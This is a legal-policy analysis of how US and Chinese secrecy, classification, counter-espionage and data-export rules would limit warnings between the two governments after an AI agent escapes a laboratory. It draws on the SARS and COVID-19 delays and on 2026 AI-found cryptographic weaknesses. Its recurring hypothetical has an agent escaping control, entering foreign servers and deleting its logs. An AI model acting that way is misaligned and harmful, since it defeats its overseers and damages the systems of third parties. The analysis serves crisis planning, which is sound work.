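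The classification level depends on the damage expected from disclosure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 13526* (2010) reserves Top Secret for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Secret and Confidential cover less severe harm. If officials have significant doubt about whether information needs classifying, they must leave it unclassified. Officials also must not classify information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment, which could matter if the escaped agent was working for the government.

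### How a developer's findings can become classified

When a developer investigates its own agent on its own computers, the findings are private information, and an agency can't classify them merely because they are dangerous. The rules for contractors with security clearances are fairly clear that information a contractor develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

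A government contract can affect whether incident details are classified. If an agency paid the developer to build the agent, the developer may have produced its findings for the government, and the contract will often specify in advance which results are classified. A contractor who finds new information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide, during which a foreign victim could be waiting for a warning.

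Incident details can also become classified through joint testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the June 2026 executive order behind the voluntary government previews of new models. It also commits the administration to working with private companies to protect computer systems. AGORA's machine-written summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), lists developing classified benchmarks for AI models among the order's measures.

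If government testers test the agent with secret questions, they may classify its answers and scores, because these could reveal the questions. The developer's own tests of the same ability would stay unclassified. Item E of the incident file could therefore contain two scores for the same ability, and the developer would be allowed to send only its own score abroad.

Incident details can also become classified when an agency combines them with intelligence, for example by putting the developer's logs in a report beside an intercepted message about the same intrusion. The report is classified, but the logs on the developer's server are not. The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that they do not reveal separately.

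An engineer with a clearance who has read the agency's report may no longer be sure which parts of the explanation came from the company's logs. The developer can reduce this risk by finishing and dating its own account before its staff read anything classified, and by having someone without access to the report write the notice.

Information the government has classified stays classified even if the developer publishes the same details. The Code of Federal Regulations states that an unauthorized disclosure of "identical or similar information" does not automatically declassify information. Independent discovery by a company presumably doesn't either. If an intelligence agency had already classified its knowledge of a flaw, its officials might be unable to confirm the flaw to a foreign counterpart who had read about it on the developer's website.

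Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the Patent Office can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the invention is purely private. In 1978 it issued such an order for a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then withdrew it after protests. Because this power applies only when someone files a patent application, it would rarely affect an incident investigation.

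### Notices that arrive from Beijing

The order can also restrict notices that the United States receives. Information that a foreign government provides in confidence is "foreign government information", and the order presumes that its unauthorized disclosure damages national security. A confidential Chinese notice about an agent in American networks could therefore become classified on receipt, even if every fact in it were harmless.

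US officials would then have to clear the notice's contents before telling the affected companies. If the two governments want notices to reach victims quickly, the sender could mark which parts the recipient may pass on. For example, a Chinese sender could put the network addresses and the fix in an open annex and keep only its comments on the developer confidential.

### Restricted Data in a transcript

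Different rules apply to nuclear-weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or otherwise removed it from the category. The definition doesn't mention ownership, and no official has to decide first that the data is secret, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

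If a transcript in item F shows the agent explaining how to shape the explosive charges around a plutonium core, the developer's ownership of the transcript would be a strong reason to treat it as unclassified under the executive order. But the passage may have been Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment the model generated it. The developer may therefore be storing nuclear secrets on an ordinary server, and the engineer who opens the transcript to check it may have no clearance to read it.

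The government has declassified a great deal of basic nuclear physics and some general facts about weapon design. An engineer may not be able to tell whether a passage about nuclear weapons is nonsense, textbook material or a real secret. The Energy Department can judge, but its answer may itself be sensitive, because an official who says that one design is harmless and another needs protection helps the reader find the better design.

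The closest legal test came in 1979, when the government obtained an injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret. A model that assembles a design from public text is in a similar position to Morland, except that it has no free-speech rights of its own.

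Someone has to recognize private information as Restricted Data, and Energy Department regulations long reserved that determination to the department's two most senior officials. The category is therefore a little less automatic than its nickname suggests, but it would be risky for a developer to send a passage that might be Restricted Data abroad before officials decide. Passing on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will help a foreign country can bring up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the sender intended to help that country.

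The United States can share Restricted Data with another country only under a cooperation agreement that meets the conditions of the Atomic Energy Act. It can share weapon-design information only with allies that have already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, in practice mainly Britain. Congress has loosened nuclear secrecy for particular purposes before, but there seems to be no general exception for warning China about an accident.

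A useful warning may not need to include the secret passage. US officials could tell Beijing that the agent had produced dangerous nuclear information and left a file with a particular name on a server in Shanghai. They would still have to consider whether the warning would confirm to China that the file was accurate. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so it would learn less from the file than a terrorist group would, but the act makes no allowance for that.

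### Who can approve disclosure to another government

Federal employees commit a crime if they knowingly pass classified information to a foreign government's representative without authorization from the president or the head of their agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) also describes civil and administrative penalties for unauthorized disclosure. A U.S. official who sends a notice through the AI incident channel therefore needs approval to include any classified information.

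The agency that originated the information normally has to consent before another agency releases it to a foreign government, so a notice with paragraphs from three agencies may need three approvals. The director of national intelligence sets the policy for releasing intelligence, and designated officials at each agency decide on releases.

The National Disclosure Policy governs the release of classified military information to other countries. Officials must find that a release fits US foreign policy and military interests, that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does, and that the United States will gain a clearly defined benefit. They should release no more than necessary. The policy gives officials standing authority to release certain kinds of information to certain countries, up to a set classification level. A committee that includes the State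 and Defense departments and the military services must approve exceptions.

Allies such as Britain receive much of their information under this standing authority. China almost certainly doesn't, although the detailed country limits are not public. US officials could easily explain the benefit of warning the Chinese government, since they would want it to stop the agent and not mistake it for an attack. They would find it harder to rely on a Chinese promise to protect the information, because they normally classify such information partly to keep it from China.

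The president can bypass all of this for information classified under the order. In May 2017 President Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops on aircraft. The intelligence reportedly came from an ally, and Trump's national security adviser called the disclosure appropriate. A president could settle a dispute over a notice to Beijing within minutes by approving it, but that wouldn't repair relations with an ally whose source the notice exposed.

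Most warnings to rivals don't need a presidential decision. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, US intelligence agencies have a "duty to warn" foreigners as well as Americans of credible and specific threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agencies can remove details of sources and methods and pass on the rest.

In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists planned to attack large gatherings in Moscow. President Putin later dismissed Western warnings as blackmail. Three days after he did so, and about two weeks after the US warning, gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City Hall concert venue. The case shows that secrecy rules do not always prevent a government from warning an adversary, but also that a warning with little supporting evidence may be easy to ignore.

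If a criminal has used the agent's instructions to prepare a poison attack in Guangzhou, the directive normally requires an agency that learns of the plan to warn the intended victims or their protectors. The duty probably doesn't apply if the agent might accidentally shut down a hospital's computers, because nobody intends to kill anyone. The agency could still choose to warn the hospital through the normal disclosure process.

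### Could the emergency clause cover a warning to Beijing?

Section 4.2(b) of the executive order provides a faster route in an emergency. It lets an agency head or designee disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible to receive it, but only when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and promptly tell the originator of the information. The information stays classified.

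The clause does not limit "life" to American lives, so an agent interfering with ventilators in a Chinese hospital could qualify. An agent copying files from a Shanghai company probably couldn't, unless the intrusion also threatened the United States. An official might argue that a prompt warning defends the homeland by preventing Chinese retaliation. That argument is plausible if Chinese forces are preparing a response, but weak if the only risk is a diplomatic protest.

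The recipient is the bigger difficulty. The clause refers to "individuals", and a separate part of the order covers disclosure to foreign governments. The drafters probably had in mind people such as police officers, doctors and utility staff, who might need one secret fact to save lives. But the clause does not expressly exclude Chinese officials, so an agency could at least argue that it covers a named duty officer in Beijing.

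The implementing directive makes this argument harder to use. Under it, the agency should brief the recipients on their duties, obtain signed nondisclosure agreements, and keep physical custody of classified material within the federal government except in the most extraordinary circumstances. A spoken warning would satisfy the custody rule, but a Chinese duty officer is unlikely to sign an American secrecy agreement and even less likely to keep the warning from superiors.

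The clause might therefore cover a short call about an imminent danger to life, but it is a poor basis for a regular channel. It also doesn't override the Atomic Energy Act, so officials can't use it to release Restricted Data. They could prepare better by agreeing on unclassified wording for likely incidents and naming people who can approve a release at night.

### Limits on contact with China's military

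If the Chinese recipient is the People's Liberation Army, section 1201 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2000 may apply too. It bars the secretary of defense from authorizing contacts between the two countries' armed forces that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects. These include nuclear operations, surveillance and reconnaissance, defenses against chemical and biological weapons, other advanced military capabilities, and the release of classified or restricted information.

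The section bans military contact only if it involves both inappropriate exposure and a resulting security risk, which gives the secretary some discretion. A US officer could probably tell a Chinese counterpart that an American AI agent had escaped and that no attack was under way. Explaining how US forces had detected the agent would be much riskier, because it could expose surveillance methods.

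The exceptions cover search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises. If an AI failure disabled hospitals and both militaries helped the patients, their cooperation might qualify. A message about an escaped AI agent is not obviously part of a humanitarian operation, so officials couldn't safely treat the humanitarian exception as general permission to send incident notices.

Section 1201 also doesn't cover contacts between civilian agencies, such as a Treasury official writing to a civilian Chinese ministry. A message from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, to a Chinese military unit is less clearly exempt. Many NSA staff are civilians, but the agency belongs to the Defense Department and a military officer normally heads it. The planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries doesn't remove the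 section's limits, because only Congress can change them.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nearly every country had reason to want to know about these weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, which should withstand future quantum computers, and were not an immediate threat to the public.

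The US government heard first, in private conversations that had been under way since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did.

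On December 2, the NSA and two other US cyber offices disclosed in a joint statement that American companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms, and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and to remove several encryption methods, some of which websites commonly use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

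At least one other company knew more. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been briefed but couldn't yet give all the details. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common kinds of public-key encryption, were affected.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also learned of the discovery privately, from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). On December 3 the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid. He wouldn't identify the algorithms, and referred reporters to the NSA for questions about why the details were secret.

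There is no public sign that Beijing received a private notice, but Chinese readers got the public warning almost immediately. 凤凰网's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026) appeared at 6:58 a.m. Beijing time on December 3, still the evening of December 2 in Washington. Drawing on a Reuters report, it noted that the NSA's two statements described the risk in noticeably different terms. A Chinese official reading the statements could learn that a problem existed, but not what it was or how urgent it was for China.

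### Were the findings classified?

The public evidence doesn't show whether the mathematics was classified. A classified channel can carry unclassified information, so Britain's account doesn't prove that it was. The NSA may also have sent its own classified assessment of a discovery that remained unclassified when held by the companies. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understood that people who knew the details were "sworn to secrecy", but that could refer to private confidentiality agreements.

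Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and exact discovery dates. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. This sounds more like a negotiated arrangement than a classification order, although companies under such an order might use similar words.

The order lists cryptology as one of its categories, and an official could easily describe the damage that publication might do. It is unclear whether the government owned or controlled the findings. If the companies made them alone and only reported them, their ownership is a strong argument that the original work stayed unclassified. If NSA mathematicians then improved the attack, the improvements would be the government's work and could be classified.

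The government may not have needed to classify the incident details to keep them secret. VandeHei compares the NSA's checks on unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company subject to these checks has reason to agree if the government asks it to stay silent. It might also face export restrictions if it explained an unpublished attack to a foreign expert. The effect on a victim abroad is much the same whether the company stays silent voluntarily or because the law requires it.

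By contrast, Anthropic published its earlier results in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but the December findings concerned cryptography that is, which is a good reason to withhold a working method until people can protect themselves.

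Secrecy is easier to defend here than for many incidents because people can begin the basic remedy without knowing the secret. A bank in Shanghai can start moving to post-quantum cryptography without knowing the attack, but it can't easily decide which systems to replace first. A rushed migration can cause failures, and Soghoian warns that it could be expensive and disruptive. Soghoian also notes that experts were already trying to infer the affected algorithms from the NSA's advice. One of them, Filippo Valsorda, suspected an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves.

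China's SM2 standard also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda was right, Chinese banks and ministries might face a similar risk, depending on how the attack works. Beijing could learn from a private notice whether SM2 was affected, without learning the method. Even that answer might help Chinese mathematicians narrow their search for the method and reveal which Chinese communications the NSA might be able to read.

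The withheld method may not stay secret. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in post-quantum technologies. This suggests that Chinese researchers have strong tools for related work, but it doesn't show that China knows the American results, because the flaws are different from those Anthropic and OpenAI found. Withholding the method may allow time for repairs, but nobody outside the small group that knows it can judge how much.

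If the findings were classified, the emergency clause would probably not allow the United States to warn China. American and British officials both said there was no immediate threat, which is hard to reconcile with the imminent danger to life that the clause requires. A warning would instead need ordinary approval from the agency that classified the information, or a decision by the president.

### Items F and H

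The table shows the likely position of hazardous transcripts (F) and intelligence on detection (H) if the developer did the original testing without a government contract.

| Material | Initial status | Who could approve sending it to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| F: biological passage | Usually unclassified | The developer, subject to export rules |
| F: cryptographic weakness | Usually unclassified | The developer, subject to export rules |
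| F: the same weakness with the NSA's secret analysis | Analysis classified | The NSA or the president |
| F: nuclear-weapon design | Restricted Data unless declassified | Nobody, unless the Energy Department first declassifies it |
| H: how an intelligence agency saw the agent | Classified | The agency under intelligence-release rules, or the president |

Item H is most sensitive when the agency saw the agent inside a Chinese network. Telling Beijing that an American agent entered a server at 3:04 a.m. may reveal that US intelligence was watching the server at that time. Deleting the sentence about surveillance doesn't hide this if the timestamp could only have come from surveillance.

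If the developer's own logs record the same address and time, officials can send those facts without revealing that an intelligence agency also had them. The notice can truthfully name the developer as its source, and Beijing can compare the details with the Chinese operator's records. If the agent deleted its logs before it reached the Chinese server, officials may have only the classified version. They could give a broader time window, such as "during the night of June 4", but the operator would have more records to search and less reason to trust the warning.

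## State secrets and work secrets in China

In the reverse case, an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and enters American companies' systems. An engineer, the laboratory's managers and a ministry might each want to tell someone in the United States about it. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) is the first limit on what they may say. It took effect in its current form on May 1, 2024, and a Japanese translation that the trade agency JETRO updated in March 2026 lists no later revision.

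### What can be a state secret

The law defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests and that, by legal procedure, only a limited group may know for a limited time. It lists these areas:

- major decisions on state affairs
- defense and the armed forces
- diplomacy, including secrets that China has promised a foreign country to keep
- economic and social development
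- science and technology
- state security work and criminal investigations
- anything else the National Administration of State Secrets Protection adds

A matter in one of these areas is a state secret only if a leak could harm national security or interests. An escaped agent could easily fall within several of these areas, because it is technology, it may disrupt an industry, and the police may open a case.

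China grades state secrets by the harm a leak would cause: "top secret" for extremely serious harm, "secret" for serious harm, and "confidential" for harm. They can usually stay classified for up to 30, 20 and 10 years, respectively.

China's definition of a state secret isn't limited, as the US executive order on classification is, to information that the government owns, produces or controls. But under the secrets administration's classification rules, in force since May 2025, officials may not classify as state secrets a company's commercial secrets, matters the public needs to know widely, information that is already lawfully public, or information whose spread nobody can control. A laboratory's own account of its agent is therefore usually not a state secret to begin with. The last exclusion might also cover a software flaw that the agent has already exposed on servers in five countries.

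### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

The secrets administration writes a list of secret matters for each field, either alone or with the central body responsible for that field. The Central Military Commission writes the military list. Government bodies then use the lists to grade what they produce. Central and provincial bodies can use all three grades, while city-level bodies can use only the lower two. Each can delegate its grading power.

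A list of secret topics can itself be a state secret, and officials publish these lists only "within a relevant range", so a private laboratory may be unable to check whether a topic is on one. A laboratory with a secret government contract has more guidance, because whenever it summarizes, edits or elaborates on a secret it was given, it must give the result the same secrecy grade as the original.

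An AI agent's escape from a test is probably not on any existing list of state secrets. The State Council's implementing regulations, in force since September 2024, cover unlisted matters that meet the legal definition of a state secret. The body concerned proposes a grade, protects the information accordingly and reports to the secrets administration or its provincial office within 10 working days. The office that receives the report has another 10 working days to decide, so the process can take four weeks. If two bodies disagree about an existing secret, the higher of the grades they propose applies until the dispute is settled.

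US officials in serious doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, but Chinese officials in doubt must protect it first and ask afterward. The Chinese approach protects secrets better but delays warnings. The regulations are much stricter about speed when a secret has leaked, requiring the responsible body to report the leak within 24 hours.

The classification rules also cover data that becomes sensitive only in combination. If the agent had passed through dozens of Chinese power companies on its way abroad, their combined logs might qualify even if no single log did. The body holding the combined logs would have to protect them and ask the industry's central authority for a decision. The rules set no deadline for the authority's answer.

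### Approval to tell a foreign party

Under the 2010 version of the law, the relevant departments of the central government or of a province could approve giving a state secret to foreigners. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which sets the old and new texts side by side, shows that this wording was removed. Article 37 now requires only that bodies follow "relevant state provisions". The implementing regulations add a review, a confidentiality agreement with the recipient and supervision of how the recipient protects the secret, but they don't name an approving office either.

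A foreign organization's office in China counts as a foreign recipient, as does a foreign employee who needs the secret for work. An official in Beijing therefore can't avoid the procedure for foreign recipients by briefing an American company's local staff. Anyone not already allowed to know a secret also needs the consent of the body that classified it. Neither the law nor the regulations contain an exception for urgent warnings to another country.

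The confidentiality agreement is an obstacle to using the AI incident channel because Washington would have to promise to protect a Chinese secret that it wanted to pass to the affected companies as quickly as possible. Officials can reduce this problem by marking the exact passages that are secret, which the rules allow. A ministry could then remove those passages and send the rest.

Secrecy can also delay a notice sent to China. If the US government sends a warning and the Chinese government promises to keep it confidential, its contents may become a Chinese state secret under the diplomatic category. The ministry that receives the warning might then need approval before telling the hosting firm in Shanghai. US law creates a similar difficulty for confidential notices from China.

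### Work secrets

A work secret is information that a government body, or another organization that handles state secrets, produces or obtains in its official work. It is not a state secret, but leaking it would cause "certain adverse effects". Minutes of a ministry meeting about the escaped agent could be work secrets, as could the ministry's questions to the laboratory.

The 2023 draft of the law referred to leaks that would hinder a body's normal work or harm national security or the public interest. Legislators replaced this with looser wording and left the details to separate rules. Under the implementing regulations, each central body draws up its own list of work secrets and files it with the secrets administration.

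Unlike state secrets, work secrets have no national system of three grades and time limits. The usual penalty for a serious leak of work secrets is disciplinary action against the officials responsible, while a person who illegally gives a state secret to a foreign organization can go to prison, in the worst cases for life. The law sets no general procedure for giving a work secret to a foreigner. The lack of one could make disclosure easier, since a ministry can presumably release its own work secrets, but an official who wants permission may not know whom to ask.

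A matter that is no longer a state secret may become a work secret. Henan province's secrecy rules, in force since February 2026, require any declassified matter that meets the definition of a work secret to be treated as one, and forbid publishing it without the consent of the body that originally classified it. An official in Henan therefore could not post an incident report online just because it had been declassified.

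### Documents that nobody marked

The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, is harder to plan for because it covers more than marked secrets. According to ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a US intelligence bulletin for companies, the revision widened the definition of espionage from state secrets and intelligence to any document, data or other material connected with national security interests, and the law leaves these terms undefined. The foreign party could be an American AI company and need not be a spy agency.

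The law prohibits stealing, spying out, buying or *illegally* providing material related to national security, but not every conversation about it. Sending a notice that the competent ministry has approved is hard to describe as illegal. An engineer who sends the same notice without telling anyone lacks that protection, and may be unable to tell in advance whether a description of a failed safeguard relates to national security.

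The 2023 wording also changed the law less than the bulletin suggests. In a 2001 interpretation of the criminal law, China's Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" as matters that bear on national security and interests and that are not yet public or should not be. The court also said that someone who supplied unmarked information to foreigners could be guilty of supplying state secrets if they knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests. Unmarked technical details were therefore already risky to share. The revision made the risk more visible and broadened the text that the state security authorities apply. These authorities are in charge of counter-espionage, according to LexisNexis' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023).

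### Reasons for the rules and objections to them

Chinese officials mostly cite technology to justify the recent changes. China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024) reports that the Justice Ministry and the secrets administration said secrets were increasingly digital and networked, and that leaks had become more varied and harder to spot. *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日* (任, 2026) argues that secrecy work must extend wherever national security extends, and rejects the common belief that secrecy concerns only officials. Since China's leaders treat AI as a matter of national security, this reasoning could bring much of an incident file within reach of the secrecy system.

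Geotechnopolit offers a more limited defense of the revision in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* Civil servants have had to protect work secrets since a 2005 law, and the United States has a similar category, "controlled unclassified information". Chinese legislators often write laws in general terms and leave the detail to later rules. Under the revision, officials must also classify only what is necessary and reasonable, and review their secrets every year. Geotechnopolit still accepts that work secrets are an "ambiguous area" and that foreign companies have reason to worry about how far later rules might reach.

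Foreign critics concentrate on that ambiguity. ODNI warned that almost any document could be considered relevant to Chinese national security. Its short bulletin comes from a counterintelligence agency, which has reason to stress the worst case, and carries a disclaimer against using it as legal analysis. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original definition of state secrets and passed after two readings instead of the usual three. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* finds that the changes mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets, but advises multinationals that deal with such organizations to take care.

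Geotechnopolit is probably right that the 2024 revision of the state-secrets law was not aimed at foreign businesses, but for incident notices its purpose matters less than its effect on cautious employees. An employee who can't see the lists of what is secret, and who faces prison for disclosing a secret but perhaps no penalty for withholding information that isn't secret, will tend to stay silent. Two epidemics provide some evidence of how this works in an emergency.

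### SARS, 2002–2003

The first known patient with SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, fell ill in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. In January 2003 provincial and national experts investigated a cluster of cases in the city of Zhongshan. They described the disease and recommended ways to control it.

Yanzhong Huang, a political scientist who studied the government's response, wrote in 2004 that the report reached the provincial health bureau on January 27 marked "top secret", and that nobody authorized to open it was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but many staff had already left for the Lunar New Year holiday. Chinese accounts date the province's circular about the Zhongshan findings to January 23, so the three-day delay, though often repeated, is uncertain. In both versions, the findings went to health institutions and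 not to the public.

The law's effect on publication is clearer. Under health secrecy rules from 1996, as Huang described them, an outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry or a body it had authorized announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed the outbreak earlier risked prosecution. Guangdong officials did not hold a press conference until February 11, 2003, after rumors had spread by text message. They reported 305 SARS cases and five deaths. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangzhou checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to several countries.

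China had no clear international duty to report sooner, because World Health Organization (WHO) rules at the time required notification only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. A WHO team reached Beijing in late February but could not visit Guangdong until early April.

Secrecy law explains less of the delay after officials announced the outbreak, because they could then have published further figures. Instead, Beijing's authorities reported far too few cases, partly because military hospitals did not report to the civilian health system. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, exposed the undercount in April. The government soon dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's count from 37 to 339.

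Deference to senior colleagues, which no secrecy rule required, also discouraged researchers from sharing findings. *Science* magazine reported in July 2003 that military researchers in Beijing had seen a coronavirus in patient samples by late February but held back, partly because a senior scientist had publicly blamed a different microbe.

The reforms that followed mostly added duties to report. China made SARS a notifiable disease in April 2003, and in May the State Council set deadlines for reporting public health emergencies to higher authorities and banned concealing them. Hospitals gained an online system for reporting cases directly to the national disease-control center. WHO rules in force since 2007 require governments to notify the organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. But China's 2004 revision of its infectious-disease law still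 let only the national health ministry, and the provincial authorities it authorized, announce outbreaks.

### January 2020

The reporting system did not prevent a similar delay when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan. The Chinese magazine Caixin reported that on January 1, 2020, a provincial health official phoned a genetic testing company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had.

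On January 3 the National Health Commission issued a nationwide notice with similar instructions. Institutions and individuals who had obtained patient samples had to destroy them or hand them to a designated storage facility, but keep their experimental records. They needed permission to release test results, and approval from the body that had commissioned the work to publish papers. The commission called the test results a "special public resource" rather than state secrets, and appears to have relied on public health and biosafety rules.

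Liu Dengfeng, a commission official, confirmed in May 2020 that the government had ordered laboratories to destroy samples. He said the order was meant to prevent accidents in laboratories not equipped to handle a dangerous unknown virus. Safety is a reasonable ground for moving or destroying samples, but it doesn't explain the restrictions on publication, because publishing a genetic sequence doesn't expose anyone to the virus.

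The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that three government laboratories had fully sequenced the coronavirus's genome more than a week before China released a sequence. Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, released the first public sequence on January 11 through an Australian colleague, who posted it online. Government laboratories shared theirs the next day. Researchers abroad began designing tests and vaccines from the published data almost immediately. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on January 12 but are not known to have accused him of leaking a state secret.

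Wuhan police had meanwhile reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. They accused him of making untrue statements that disturbed public order, which was not a secrecy charge either. After Li died of COVID-19, national investigators found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it.

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, blamed the law, saying on state television on January 27 that a local government could disclose such information only with authorization. The restriction was real, but it can't account for the whole delay, since the national authorities could have authorized an announcement at any time. According to another Associated Press investigation, the head of the health commission privately told provincial officials on January 14 that the situation was the most severe challenge since SARS. The leadership warned the public on January 20.

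In both epidemics, legal rules kept the people who knew most from speaking first, and political caution then delayed those who were allowed to speak. The State Secrets Law seems to have mattered directly in 2003 but much less in 2020, when ordinary administrative orders had a similar effect. After an AI incident, a ministry could likewise order a laboratory to hand over its logs and get approval for every statement, without classifying anything as secret.

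China has since tried to protect people who report outbreaks early. Under an infectious-disease law that took effect in September 2025, they are not liable if a suspected outbreak turns out to be a false alarm. The law protects only reports about disease made to the Chinese authorities, so it would not help an engineer who warned an American company about an AI agent.

### The engineer, the managers and the ministry

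If the Chinese laboratory is private and built its agent without government money, the engineer who finds the escape can repeat to an American colleague whatever the laboratory has already published. The engineer needs the employer's permission to share anything else, even the fact that the incident happened (item A), because unpublished company information may be a trade secret. An engineer who acts alone may also have to explain why they went to a foreigner first. It is safer to tell the managers and press them to act.

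The managers have more freedom. If the laboratory handles no state secrets, they probably don't need approval under the State Secrets Law to share their own account of the incident, the traces the agent left, or the reason a safeguard failed (items A, B and D). China's separate rules on data, software flaws and technology exports may still require approval. If a ministry joins the investigation, its questions and instructions may be work secrets, so the managers would do well to finish their own account before then. The same applies to an American developer before its staff read classified reports.

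If the laboratory built the agent under a secret government contract, the managers need the consent of the body that classified the project, and then the review for foreign disclosure. They might need both even to admit that the agent exists.

The ministry can release its own unclassified findings after an internal secrecy review, but it cannot release another body's secrets on its own authority. If a Chinese security service detected the agent inside an American network (item H), the ministry would need that service's consent to explain how the agent was detected. As in the American case, it would not need that consent if it could cite matching entries in the laboratory's own logs instead.

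| Speaker | Could probably say without secrecy approval | Permission needed to say more | Where the law is vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What the laboratory has published | The employer's, and that of any official body whose information is involved | Whether unpublished details relate to national security |
| Managers, no secret work | The laboratory's own account of items A, B and D | The ministry's, for anything it supplied | Whether a list they can't see covers the incident |
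| Managers, secret contract | What the government has already released | That of the body that graded the project, then a foreign-disclosure review | Which office completes the review |
| Ministry | Its own findings, after internal review | That of the body that graded each secret, with a confidentiality agreement | Who can approve an urgent notice, and how fast |

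## China's rules on data, software flaws and technology leaving the country

Even if a private Chinese laboratory's incident file contains no state secrets, the laboratory can't simply email it to an American company. Other Chinese rules, run by different authorities, restrict the sharing of certain data, software flaws and technologies. The rules on software flaws are probably the biggest obstacle to a useful notice. They allow the laboratory to tell an American software maker about a flaw in its program, but not to tell the American company whose server the agent entered through that flaw.

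### Important data

China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), an English translation, defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", so server logs and transcripts count. The law grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm a leak or misuse could do. Ministries and regions draw up their own catalogs of important data. Under the State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), regulations in force since January 2025, data is important if its leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety.

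*Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026) describes a March 2024 national standard that all these catalogs must follow. Most of an incident file would probably not qualify as important data. For example, the network addresses that an agent used against American companies (item B) reveal little about China. If the agent passed through a Chinese power company on its way abroad, logs showing how that company protects its control systems would be much more likely to qualify.

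The Cyberspace Administration of China must assess the risks before important data leaves the country. Sacks, Luo and Webster (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking*, date this system to September 2022 and note that it also covers personal data on a million or more people. The company first carries out its own assessment, then applies through the provincial office. The administration has 45 working days to decide after accepting the application, and can take longer if the case is complicated. Approval lasts three years, so a developer could arrange in advance to exchange logs regularly with a foreign partner, but not with a victim it doesn't yet know about.

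Rules issued in March 2024 made the system less strict. A company doesn't have to seek an assessment for important data unless an authority has told it that the data is important or has announced this publicly. Secrecy law has the opposite default. The 2024 rules also exempt personal data that must go abroad in an emergency to protect a person's life, health or property. The laboratory could use this exemption to send an American hospital the names of patients whose care the agent had disrupted. Important data appears to have no such exemption.

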